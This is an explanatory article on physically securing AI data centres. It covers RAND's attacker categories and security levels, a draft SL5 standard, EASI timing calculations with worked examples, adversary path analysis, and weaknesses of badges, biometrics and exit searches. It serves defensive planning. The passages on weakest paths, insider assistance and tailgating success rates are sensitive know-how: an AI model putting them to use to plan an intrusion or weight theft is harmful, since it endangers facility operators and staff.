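# Physical Security of AI Computing Facilities: Guards, Robots, Access Controls and Decoys

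## What an AI computing facility protects, and from whom

An AI computing facility is a data centre built to train and run artificial intelligence models. It holds racks of accelerators (specialised chips that do the arithmetic), fast networks that join them into one large machine, and storage for the data and the models. Physical security is the part of its defence that deals with people and objects on the site. It includes fences, walls, doors, alarms, guards, and rules on who may go where. It overlaps with cybersecurity because someone standing next to a server can often do things that a remote hacker cannot.

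Most of the public debate concerns the secrecy of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights could run a model for an estimated half a cent or less per roughly 750 words. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove any safety training the developer put in.

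A facility also protects the chips themselves. Accelerators are expensive, and stealing one transfers computing power from its owner to someone else. Much less has been published about this kind of theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal of devices and storage among the ways to steal AI secrets, but it focuses on the information the hardware holds.

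The remaining asset is continued operation. *Data Center Security Principles*, a 2026 guide from the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security firms, lists communications, finance, health care and energy as sectors that depend on data centres. Thiergart's concern is narrower and more speculative. She argued that once AI models do much of AI research themselves, progress could compound so quickly that a developer who lost a few weeks might never catch up. Rivals would then have a growing motive to sabotage each other, even if neither had anything left to steal.

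### Theft and sabotage

A thief has to get the stolen material out of the facility, which gives the defender another chance to stop the theft. Guards can search people at the exit, the operator can ban phones and storage devices near the machines, and network hardware can limit how fast data leaves. Rate limits are useful because model weights are large. RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes, and at the fourth of its five security levels it asks for hardware that caps the output rate. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte would take about eleven and a half days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure, with some considering it extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considering it ineffective and badly disruptive.

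An intruder might steal data without carrying anything out, by leaving behind a small device that transmits it. RAND therefore also recommends regular sweeps for unauthorised devices. Exit checks are more useful against chip theft, because the thief has to carry the chips through a door and past a fence.

Arresting a saboteur after an attack does not undo the damage, so the defender has to stop the attack before it reaches its target or recover from it quickly. Some attackers never cross the fence, as the drone strikes of 2026 showed. Thiergart described a subtler kind of sabotage, tampering that is hard to detect and only gradually makes a system underperform. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists among the dangers the poisoning of training runs and the manipulation of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save partway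 through training. If an intruder has already got inside and done this, the operator needs integrity checks to detect it.

These two aims sometimes conflict. A checkpoint lets a training run resume after damage, but it is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. The Security Industry Association advises owners to plan to switch to alternate sites almost immediately, which is sensible against sabotage. But RAND treats additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a route to theft and wants the weights kept on a small number of monitored systems. At its highest security level, RAND puts secrecy first and bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault.

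RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft, not integrity or availability, so a facility could in principle meet a high level on the scale and still be shut down by one attack on its power supply. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later work by the scale's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage that includes facility security.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

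To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, and worked with the experts to rate how feasible each was for five categories of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1, and adjusted the results over several rounds of comment.

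The categories, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), describe the size of an operation, not who runs it. One intelligence agency may run routine operations at OC4 and reserve OC5 for a few priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the categories and the levels in 2026 and extended them to protecting research ideas.

| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Matching level | Physical measures for the data centre |
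|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Those of an ordinary cloud provider |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Guards; entry for authorised people only; restricted and logged visits |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 | Guarded or locked at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for devices |
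| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | More guarding, by people and machines; meticulous logs of all access; no devices near the weights |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Much more guarding; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections |

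Each level includes the measures of the lower levels. Insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, share a row with crime syndicates, although a disgruntled researcher does not have a million-dollar budget. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND also makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

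RAND lists unauthorised physical access as one of nine categories of attack, with entries ranging from planting a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover. Strong defences elsewhere do not make up for weak physical security, since a thief needs only one working route. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers about physical attacks varied widely. They disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmark tables mostly describe physical measures with short labels and do not specify the number of guards or the response time. The upper half of the scale is therefore best read as structured expert judgement.

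AI companies do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She said explicitly that this was her own estimate, and it is now more than a year old. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contains a similar judgement, that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced states.

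RAND has partly changed its view on whether anyone could build an SL5 facility. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technology is already sufficient for purpose-built SL5 centres that do inference, which means running a finished model. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out training and most commercial service. It also urges others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion has yet to be tested in an actual building.

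### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's table lacks the detail needed to build a facility, and the SL5 Task Force has tried to supply some of it. Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group plans to produce a draft technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. In 2025, Thiergart said the group had about 40 participants from across the industry. MATS, an AI safety research programme, now reports that more than 100 specialists are involved, from AI developers, the US intelligence community and elsewhere, and that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

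Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, is designed for the attacker in the last row of the table, who has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The drafters included only requirements with long lead times, such as construction and hardware procurement. They reasoned that an operator who wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start now, because a building can't be hardened quickly after it is built. The standard is a partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and adds guidance and specific values for AI facilities to existing controls. It is not binding, and the drafters accept that some requirements may need government help.

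The standard divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area where the operator may store or process protected information, and every system with a network path to that information must be inside one. Systems in a Black Zone have no such path. A room with a terminal that can reach the protected network must therefore follow the Red Zone rules, even if only ordinary work is done there. Both zones may share a building. A Red Zone may also span several sites, in which case traffic from the innermost systems, those with direct access to the weights, must travel between buildings through hardened and alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted.

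The construction rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous shell with enough soundproofing to stop eavesdroppers. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Shielding contains the equipment's electromagnetic signals, from which someone outside might recover data. The rules also ban wireless devices, so all equipment must be connected by cable. Other rules cover entry vestibules, staff vetting and alarm response. Most of the building specification serves secrecy, as one would expect from its origin, and measures such as soundproofing do not protect the power supply.

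### From the fence to the rack

The drafters expect a Red Zone to sit inside other protected rings, and most large sites use a similar order. From the outside in, the layers are the site perimeter with its fence and gates, the building's outer walls and entrances, controlled areas inside the building, the data hall (the Red Zone in an SL5 facility), and the rack that holds the machines. Security people call this defence in depth. The Security Industry Association explains that each layer should make up for the weakness or failure of another.

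Layered security works only if the layers fail separately. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, counting both digital and physical layers. Most of the difficulty is in making them independent. If the front gate and the data hall check badges against the same database, one wrong entry can let an intruder through both.

The layers also protect some assets better than others. Weights and chips are in the middle of the site, behind every layer. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment often stand outdoors, with little protection beyond the fence. A saboteur may therefore have far fewer layers to get through than a thief.

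The defence has five functions along that path: deter, detect, assess, delay and respond. Suppose someone climbs the fence after dark. Lights and visible guards have already failed to deter them. A sensor on the fence detects the movement, and an operator checks a camera image to assess whether a person or a fox caused it. Locked doors delay the intruder while the response force, the people who can physically stop them, travels to the spot.

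If any one of the middle functions is missing, the others lose most of their value. A strong door with no sensor gives the intruder all night to work on it. A sensor whose alarms nobody checks is little better, and a prompt, correct alarm is useless if the guards arrive after the intruder has finished. Security engineers can calculate in advance whether the guards would arrive in time. Deterrence is harder to count on because it depends on the intruder's fear of being caught, and the OC4 and OC5 attackers in RAND's scheme work with legal cover from a state.

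### What ordinary data centres have

Commercial data centres already use this layered approach. On RAND's scale, a standard cloud provider's data centre meets the physical requirements of SL1, and one that has guards, admits only authorised people and logs visits meets those of SL2. The industry's own statement of good practice is the Security Industry Association's list of 12 principles. The planning principles are to involve security staff before buying land, design protection in from the start and base spending on a formal risk assessment. Others concern access, such as giving each person only the access they need and trusting no user or device by default. The rest deal mainly with upkeep, simplicity, and the ability to recover and expand.

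An SL5 designer would agree with most of this, but the 12 principles set no wall rating, staffing level or response time, so the operator of almost any building could endorse them all. The Association presents them as a foundation for more detailed guidance to come.

The two approaches differ on how far security should disrupt operations. The Association wants "proportionate friction", a customer experience as seamless as possible, and, when two measures offer equal protection at equal cost, the one that disrupts operations less. RAND's SL5 accepts supervision of everyone who enters and puts security ahead of availability. An operator with paying customers has good reasons not to work that way, and this is probably a larger obstacle to adopting SL5 than the cost of the walls.

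The most widely used general security standards were not designed for AI training sites, though many of their controls still apply, according to a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation. Outside classified settings, these standards rarely recommend adequate protection against leaking signals. There is also no official guidance on the buildings yet. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a separate initiative. NIST has put facility construction and physical security on the agenda of a workshop.

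The public record therefore consists mostly of frameworks, expert estimates and draft requirements. It lacks evidence from working AI sites about how often people try to get in, how quickly guards arrive, how many alarms are false, and what independent testers found when they tried to enter. Operators have an obvious reason to keep such figures private. The nearest substitutes come from nuclear security, intelligence-community building rules and laboratory research on security robots, but none fits an AI facility perfectly. Counts of known incidents would also be an unreliable guide, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

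## How detection, delay and response are timed against an intruder

Security engineers treat a break-in as a race between an intruder, who has a series of tasks to complete, and a response force, which must arrive before the intruder finishes. Most of the published methods for timing this race come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, which developed them for nuclear sites. The same calculations would work for a data hall or a transformer yard, given figures for that site.

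An intruder starts making progress at the fence, but guards start responding only after something detects the intruder. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, therefore count the time a task takes as delay only if detection has already happened. Trainers still teach this rule. "Delay after detection" is the first principle listed in the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of slides on protecting research reactors from sabotage.

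The position of a sensor therefore matters as much as its quality. If a door takes ten minutes to break through, a sensor on its outer face gives the guards nearly all of that time to respond. If the only sensor is in the room behind the door, the guards get none of it.

Response time includes the time to communicate the alarm, assess it, call out the response force and deploy it, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international training course. Even fast guards may arrive too late if nuisance alarms have made the control room slow to react.

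### The EASI method

The standard teaching tool is EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI* as a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It estimates the probability of interruption (P_I), the chance that the response force arrives before the intruder finishes.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the procedure. The analyst draws the site, works out what an intruder might want there, and picks one adversary path to the target. The analyst then divides the path into tasks, such as crossing a yard or breaking a lock, and gives each task a chance of detection, an average duration and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration varies. Finally, the analyst adds the chance that an alarm reaches the response force, and the mean and standard deviation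 of the response time.

The calculation takes each detection point in turn and multiplies three things: the chance that detection first happens there, the chance that the alarm gets through, and the chance that the intruder's remaining tasks take longer than the response. Adding up the results for all the points gives

$$P_I=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{j<i}(1-P_{D,j})\right]P_{D,i}\,P_C\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_R^2}}\right)$$

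Here P_D,i is the chance of detection at point i and P_C is the chance of communicating the alarm. The time the intruder still needs after point i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², which is the sum of the variances of the remaining tasks. The response time has mean μ_R and variance σ_R². Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which turns a time margin into a probability. It gives 0.5 if the intruder and the guards need the same time on average, and close to 1 if the intruder needs longer by a margin that is large compared with the variation in these times.

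This is the form Rivera and colleagues give. The 1978 version differs only in replacing each (1 − P_D,j) with (1 − P_D,j P_C), so an alarm that fails to get through counts as a miss and the next sensor can still alert the guards. In the newer form, P_I can never exceed P_C, however many sensors the site has. The older form lets P_I exceed P_C, which is reasonable if communication failures are independent but overestimates P_I if a single radio network failure would silence every alarm.

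In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, then gets through two locked doors. An outside camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting them, and each door sensor has a 0.97 chance. With guards four minutes away, the probability of interruption, P_I, is only 0.35. The second door sensor adds almost nothing because the saboteur needs only six more seconds after setting it off. Improving the camera's detection chance to 0.8 raises P_I to 0.75, while halving the response time instead raises it to 0.91.

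Arriving is only half of the guards' job. Sandia defines the probability of neutralisation, P_N, as the chance that the response force gains complete physical control of the intruders once it has interrupted them. The effectiveness of the whole system on that path is the product:

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

If guards arrive in time in 88% of attempts but win only half of the confrontations, the system stops 44% of attacks.

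### A worked exercise

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis Subgroup* (2011), a classroom exercise with solutions, applies EASI to sabotage at a fictional reactor site. The response force takes 146 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 44 seconds, and an alarm has a 0.97 chance of reaching it. Any detection comes at the end of a task. The table's first four columns follow Sandia's exercise, and the last two come from applying the 1978 formula to its figures.

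| Task | Chance of detection | Mean time (s) | Time left afterwards (s) | Chance that guards arrive in that time | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the outer wall | 0.01 | 10 | 310 | over 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Run to the inner fence | 0.01 | 124 | 186 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Climb the inner fence | 0.01 | 10 | 176 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Run to the reactor building | 0.80 | 12 | 164 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
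| Get through the vehicle doors | 0.80 | 60 | 104 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Run to the inner room | 0.01 | 14 | 90 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |
| Get into the inner room | 0.95 | 45 | 45 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Carry out the sabotage | 1.00 | 45 | 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The total probability of stopping the saboteur is 0.54, so the saboteur succeeds nearly half the time even though detection at some point on this path is certain. The first strong sensor, on the run to the building, contributes about 0.48 of that total. When it detects the saboteur, the guards have only 18 seconds to spare on average, and the combined standard deviation of their response time and the saboteur's remaining time is about 51 seconds. The strong sensors further in mostly detect the saboteur too late for the guards to stop the attack.

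The exercise then changes the site one step at a time. Cutting the mean response time to 90 seconds raises P_I to 0.88. Reproducing that figure requires the standard deviation to fall too, to about 27 seconds, which fits the software's default of roughly 30% of the mean (Gordon and Wyss, 2005, *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*). If the standard deviation stayed at 44 seconds, P_I would be about 0.84, so about four percentage points of the improvement come from guards responding more consistently, not faster.

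Adding two minutes of delay at the target brings P_I to 0.99. The last change, a vibration sensor on the inner fence, leaves it at 0.99. That doesn't make it a bad sensor. With the original 146-second response and no extra delay, a fence sensor with a 0.8 chance of detection would have raised P_I from 0.54 to about 0.68. By the time the exercise adds it, there is almost nothing left to gain. (The 0.99 is also higher than the 0.97 chance of communication, so it depends on the older formula's assumption that each alarm gets an independent chance of reaching the guards.)

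### The critical detection point

Analysts often use a simpler method with fixed times, adding up task times backwards from the end of the path until the total exceeds the response time. This gives the critical detection point, the last point at which detection still leaves the response force enough time. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory give the example of a theft with a 100-second response, counting back from the exit with 10 seconds to get over the fence, 30 to reach it, and so on into the building. P_I is then the chance of detecting the intruder at or before the critical point.

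In Sandia's exercise, the critical detection point starts at the intruder's run to the reactor building. The faster response moves it inward to the vehicle doors, and the extra delay moves it to the inner room. Each move adds another strong sensor that can detect the intruder early enough for guards to respond in time.

The simple method can mislead because it counts a one-second margin as success. On the original path it gives 0.81, while EASI gives 0.54. With the 90-second response the figures are 0.96 and 0.88, and with the added delay both are about 0.99. The methods disagree most when most of the detection happens at a point where little time remains. An operator who relied only on the simple method would think the site much safer than it is.

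Rivera and colleagues expect a well-informed intruder to avoid notice up to the critical point and to care only about speed after it. A defender should therefore put detection early on the path and delay late, close to the target. A patrol robot adds a useful chance of detection only on the part of its route before the critical point, and the time an intruder wastes on a decoy counts as delay only if an alarm has already gone out.

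Thieves usually face a longer path than saboteurs. In another part of the exercise, the intruder steals reactor fuel from a vault on the same site, and P_I is 0.99. Getting through the vault wall takes 195 seconds, collecting the fuel takes another 120, and leaving takes 140 more, during which the guards can still catch the thief. Chip theft from a data centre would have a similar timeline, but the timeline for transmitting model weights from inside looks more like that of sabotage.

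### Finding the weakest path

EASI evaluates one path at a time, and the result doesn't show how vulnerable other paths are. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a version for personal computers, directs users with complex sites to a separate program that searches the whole facility for its most vulnerable paths.

Such a search starts from an adversary sequence diagram. The analyst divides the site into areas, from outside the fence to the target, and lists every way through each layer between them, such as gates, fences, doors, walls, roofs and ducts. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* says that a typical facility has hundreds of paths. Its simplified sample site has five layers, with two, three, three, two and two ways through, and a single vault at the end, which makes 72 routes in. For theft, the analyst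 also has to consider the way out, which raises the number of combinations to 72 squared, or 5,184. An intruder can also use force, stealth or deceit at each layer.

Some routes skip a layer of security. In a variant of the sample site, the target enclosure shares a wall with the outer part of the building, so an intruder who goes through that wall never enters the controlled room. A data hall whose back wall is also the building's outside wall would have the same fault. Someone checking a list of security measures could easily miss it, because every measure on the list is present and working.

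Sandia's search programs, ASSESS and its successor ATLAS, combine the diagram with a library of detection chances and delay times. They rank the paths by P_I using a shortest-path algorithm, the kind that finds the quickest route on a road map. The site's overall rating is the lowest effectiveness on any path. Strengthening a door doesn't raise that rating if the weakest path goes through the wall beside it, which is why the National Nuclear Security Administration pairs delay after detection with "balanced delay".

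These programs' ranking of paths is more trustworthy than the values they calculate for each path. They use fixed times, usually pessimistic ones, and Rivera and colleagues advise considerable scepticism about the resulting values until someone has studied the worst paths in more detail. Adding uncertainty is not simple, because ordinary shortest-path algorithms assume that the best complete route is made up of the best partial routes, which may not be true when times vary.

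An AI facility needs a separate analysis of intruder paths for each target. If a fence is the only layer around an electrical transformer and detection happens at the fence, the only delay that counts is the time an intruder takes to get from the fence to the transformer, which may be a few seconds at a run. Better locks on the data hall would not slow an intruder on this path. The operator would need to detect people before they reach the fence, put barriers around the transformer, or station guards very close by.

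### What the model gets wrong

According to Bennett's original paper, the method's usefulness depends on whether the user can identify the important paths and find realistic data for them. Both are difficult. For example, a table in Shull (2021), *Selection Optimization of Testing Analysis*, shows that a site needs 30 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a sensor detects at least 90% of intruders. Seven would give only 50% confidence. Shull also identifies the critical detection point as the thing most likely to change after performance testing, so a disappointing test can change which sensors matter as well as lower the estimated chance of detection.

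The formula also assumes that sensors fail independently. In the exercise, two devices cover the inner room. One misses half of intruders and the other misses a tenth, so the calculated chance that both miss is 0.05 and the chance of detection is 0.95. If whatever defeats the better device also defeats the other, the chance of detection is 0.90 and the miss rate is twice the calculated rate. The error grows as the analyst multiplies more sensors together, so the sites with the highest calculated chance of detection depend most on this assumption.

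Gordon and Wyss examined a severe case, in which an intruder attacks the security system's computer network before physically breaking in. They assumed that an intruder who got into a network could defeat everything it controlled. In one of their examples, with three layers of protection, breaking into two networks removed detection from every layer. The barriers would still delay the intruder for nearly half an hour, but P_I on that path is zero because the guards would not know to respond. Adding a network attack was worthwhile only if the network was weak and controlled something important. If physical detection was already poor, the intruder did better to skip the network attack and walk in. These results support spending on physical and network security together, though the study's probabilities were arbitrary test values, not measurements.

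In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath of Texas A&M tried to avoid relying on a single fixed path. They ran 100,000 simulated attacks on a hypothetical nuclear site for various combinations of intruder strategy and insider help, and let the critical detection point change with the path. The average P_I was 0.86 against an intruder who chose routes at random and 0.83 against one who knew the layout, the defences and the critical point. Insider help made more difference. On the most vulnerable path, P_I fell to 0.81 when an insider removed a detection element, 0.77 when the insider removed a delay element, and 0.73 when the insider removed both.

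These insiders only assist somebody else's break-in. An insider acting alone fits the model much less well, because a person who is allowed to be in the room sets off no alarm, so there is no response to time. In its 2007 course, Sandia analyses insiders separately, with worksheets, reasoning that their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of the system. Deception causes a similar problem. An analyst can represent a stolen badge and PIN by setting the detection chance at one entrance to zero, as in the 2011 exercise, but only if the analyst has thought of that possibility.

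EASI assumes a single intruder or one group that stays together. Attacks from two sides, and diversions that draw off some of the guards, require what Sandia calls scenario analysis, in which experts work through a detailed attack plan on a map or in a simulation. Neutralisation also requires scenario analysis. The 2007 course called its own classroom shortcut for getting P_E from a path model "now-discredited", and said that working analysts would build the path into a full scenario and simulate it. US nuclear facilities combine simulations with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team plays against the guards. *A Complex Systems Approach to More Resilient Multi-Layered Security Systems*, later work from Sandia, checks its interruption-based method against a force-on-force simulator. Agreement between the two gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but the simulator is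 also a model.

### More realistic delay times

Rivera and colleagues addressed weaknesses in the estimates of how long barriers delay an intruder. Tests are expensive, so many tasks have only one to three trials. The same testers often repeat a task and get faster with practice, while a real intruder usually has one attempt. Analysts have compensated by assuming that the intruder does everything unusually quickly. These assumptions add up over a long path, and splitting one task into six smaller ones can shorten the calculated total even though the attack is the same.

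EASI models an intruder's task times with a normal distribution, which extends below zero and so gives negative times a small probability. Rivera and colleagues instead used a lognormal distribution, which permits only positive times and has a long tail for attempts that take much longer than usual.

They used Bayesian statistics to compensate for the lack of tests, starting from a prior estimate and updating it with new evidence. In their illustration, experts expect a task to take 30 units of time, but a single test takes 15. The updated estimate is 24.1. If ten tests average 15, the estimate falls to 16.1, because expert judgement counts for less as test data accumulate.

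They tried the method on real test data for seven barriers, comprising 28 tasks. The average times added up to 3,227 seconds, or about 54 minutes. The traditional range, plus or minus 50%, ran from 27 to 81 minutes. The Bayesian calculation gave a median of 58 minutes, with a 95% range from 38 minutes to nearly four hours. If detection is immediate and guards need 30 minutes to respond, a site planning for the traditional worst case would have to pay for thicker walls or closer guards, while one using the Bayesian worst case would have eight minutes to spare. The four-hour figure is much less useful because it mostly reflects how little anyone knew about a few of the tasks.

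Relying on the more comfortable low end would be risky, because both EASI and the Bayesian method add up task times as if they were independent, so a fast result on one task tends to cancel out a slow result on another. A skilled and well-equipped team is likely to be fast at most tasks, which would push the quickest plausible attack time back towards the traditional figure. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the old test reports seldom make clear how skilled the testers were, and they considered their method not quite ready for working analysts. The method also still needs someone to choose the path. For an AI site that expects RAND's OC5 attackers, who have years to rehearse, the pessimistic times may be more accurate.

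## Doors, credentials and the people allowed through them

The timing calculations assign every door a delay and a chance of detection, but both can be close to zero for someone whose badge opens the door. The defence then depends on who gets a badge and whether the person using it is the person it was issued to.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed published requirements for doors and staff at AI sites. Evidence on how such controls perform comes mainly from covert tests at US government buildings, which are far more open to the public than a data hall.

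### One technician's route to a server

At a well-protected site, a technician replacing a failed part must pass through a gate, a building entrance, a vestibule and a cage, which is a mesh enclosure around one group of racks. The machine itself is in a cabinet, a rack with its own lock. Each check along the way establishes one narrow fact, and the operator assumes whatever the checks don't establish.

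| Step | What the operator verifies | What the operator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at the gate | The face matches a document, and the name is on the visitor list | The document is genuine, and the right person approved the visit |
| Badge | A card with a valid number is at the reader | Its rightful holder is carrying it |
| PIN | Someone knows the number | The holder has not shared it |
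| Biometric scan | A finger, face or iris closely resembles a stored record | The record belongs to the right person, and the scan comes from a living body |
| Vestibule | Only one person is between the doors | That person is acting freely and still has a reason to enter |
| Escort | An approved employee is with the visitor | The escort is watching and understands the work |
| Cage | The credential is valid for this group of machines | The sides and top are as strong as the door |
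| Cabinet | A known credential opened the lock at a known time | The person did only the approved work |
| Exit search | The searcher found nothing forbidden | The searcher would have noticed it |

If a false name is put on the visitor list before a technician arrives, even a careful guard will admit the wrong person. Someone at the site should therefore confirm the visit with whoever runs the machines, using contact details that the visitor did not supply.

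Cages matter most in shared buildings, where one company's technicians may work a few metres from another company's servers. If the mesh stops short of the ceiling, someone could climb over it and bypass even a very good lock. The SL5 draft leaves open whether the systems that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building within the Red Zone.

The public evidence on searches is discouraging. *Federal Protective Service* (2025) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into federal buildings, and contract guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. A storage drive can be much smaller than a baton, and so harder to find. But far fewer people leave a data hall than enter a federal building, so guards can spend longer on each one. If nobody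 may bring a device in, guards also have fewer innocent objects to sort through.

One of the SL5 draft's own rules makes the exit search harder. Thiergart and colleagues require transfers that exceed the innermost systems' output cap to travel on encrypted physical media, so some staff will have a legitimate reason to carry drives past the guards. The guards must then tell approved drives from any others. The draft asks for "appropriate physical safeguards" during these transfers but does not specify them. Numbered, sealed containers and two couriers would be an obvious start.

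### When a biometric reader is wrong

A biometric reader compares a fresh scan with a stored record and gives the match a score. The operator sets the threshold, which is the lowest score that opens the door. Raising it makes the reader less likely to admit an unauthorized person (false acceptance) but more likely to turn away an authorized one (false rejection).

At a hypothetical site, 200 people each use a door reader four times a day. The reader wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users and wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors. It will therefore reject genuine users about 16 times a day, or 4,000 times over 250 working days. If one impostor tries the door in that time, the guard who handles rejections will still spend nearly all of that work on genuine users.

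The guard's decision then largely determines how secure the door is. If the guard wrongly admits one impostor in 20, the impostor's total chance of entry is

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

This is about 50 times the reader's own error rate. If the operator tightens the threshold so that the reader accepts only 0.01% of impostors but rejects 5% of genuine users, the guard must check 40 people a day, and an impostor's chance of entry is still about 5%. The operator would gain more by making the manual check stricter, for example by having a colleague who knows the person come to the door.

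These figures assume that the user presents a badge first, so the reader compares the scan with only one record. A reader that works without a badge has to compare the scan with every record. With 500 people enrolled and a 0.1% chance of a false match with each, an impostor has about a 39% chance of matching somebody (1 − 0.999^500).

### Combining factors

Security engineers call the badge, the PIN and the biometric scan "factors". Requiring all three helps a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose an impostor has a 5% chance of holding a working copy of a badge, a 2% chance of knowing its PIN and a 0.1% chance of passing the biometric scan. The chance of all three is one in a million. But if many staff keep the PIN with the badge, and an impostor with the badge therefore has a 50% chance of knowing the PIN, the chance of all three rises to one in 40,000.

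A shared failure matters even more. Let c be the chance of an event that defeats every factor at once, such as a false entry in the database that all the readers use. Then

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p_{\text{badge}}\,p_{\text{PIN}}\,p_{\text{biometric}}$$

If c is one in a thousand, P is also about one in a thousand, however small the other three numbers are. A fourth factor would add inconvenience but almost no security, so the operator should spend the money on protecting the database instead.

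The SL5 draft requires multi-factor authentication in vestibules, which are meant to prevent people from sharing credentials. It does not specify the factors. A badge and a PIN would satisfy the wording, but an employee can lend both to a colleague, so preventing sharing probably requires a biometric scan or a guard who checks faces.

### Ways through and around a controlled door

Tailgating requires no false credential, because people hold doors for each other and an ordinary door stays open long enough for two people to pass through. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) describes covert tests from 2025 at medical sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public at 16 sites and got in at eight, reaching staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five sites, and staff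 at two sites questioned them after they had entered.

Those tests covered tailgating only as part of a wider problem, and the investigators tried doors when they saw a chance. GAO did not choose a sample that represented all the department's sites, so "half" is not a failure rate, even for hospitals. Still, locks stopped the investigators more often than staff did, which supports building the control into the door instead of relying on employees to challenge strangers.

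The SL5 draft requires access control vestibules at every entry to and exit from a Red Zone, with interlocked doors and sensors that detect a second person. These vestibules slow entry. If each passage takes 20 seconds, one vestibule needs 20 minutes to admit a shift of 60 people. If a site has too few vestibules, staff will soon look for another way in.

The vestibule's head count doesn't catch an intruder with a copied credential, because only one person enters. Some older access cards transmit a fixed number with no cryptographic check, so a copy works as well as the original and the log records an entry by the rightful holder. Newer cards hold a secret key and use it to answer a different challenge each time. Replacing the cards solves the problem only once the readers stop accepting the old ones. A system can also raise an alarm when someone at the entrance presents a card already logged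 as inside.

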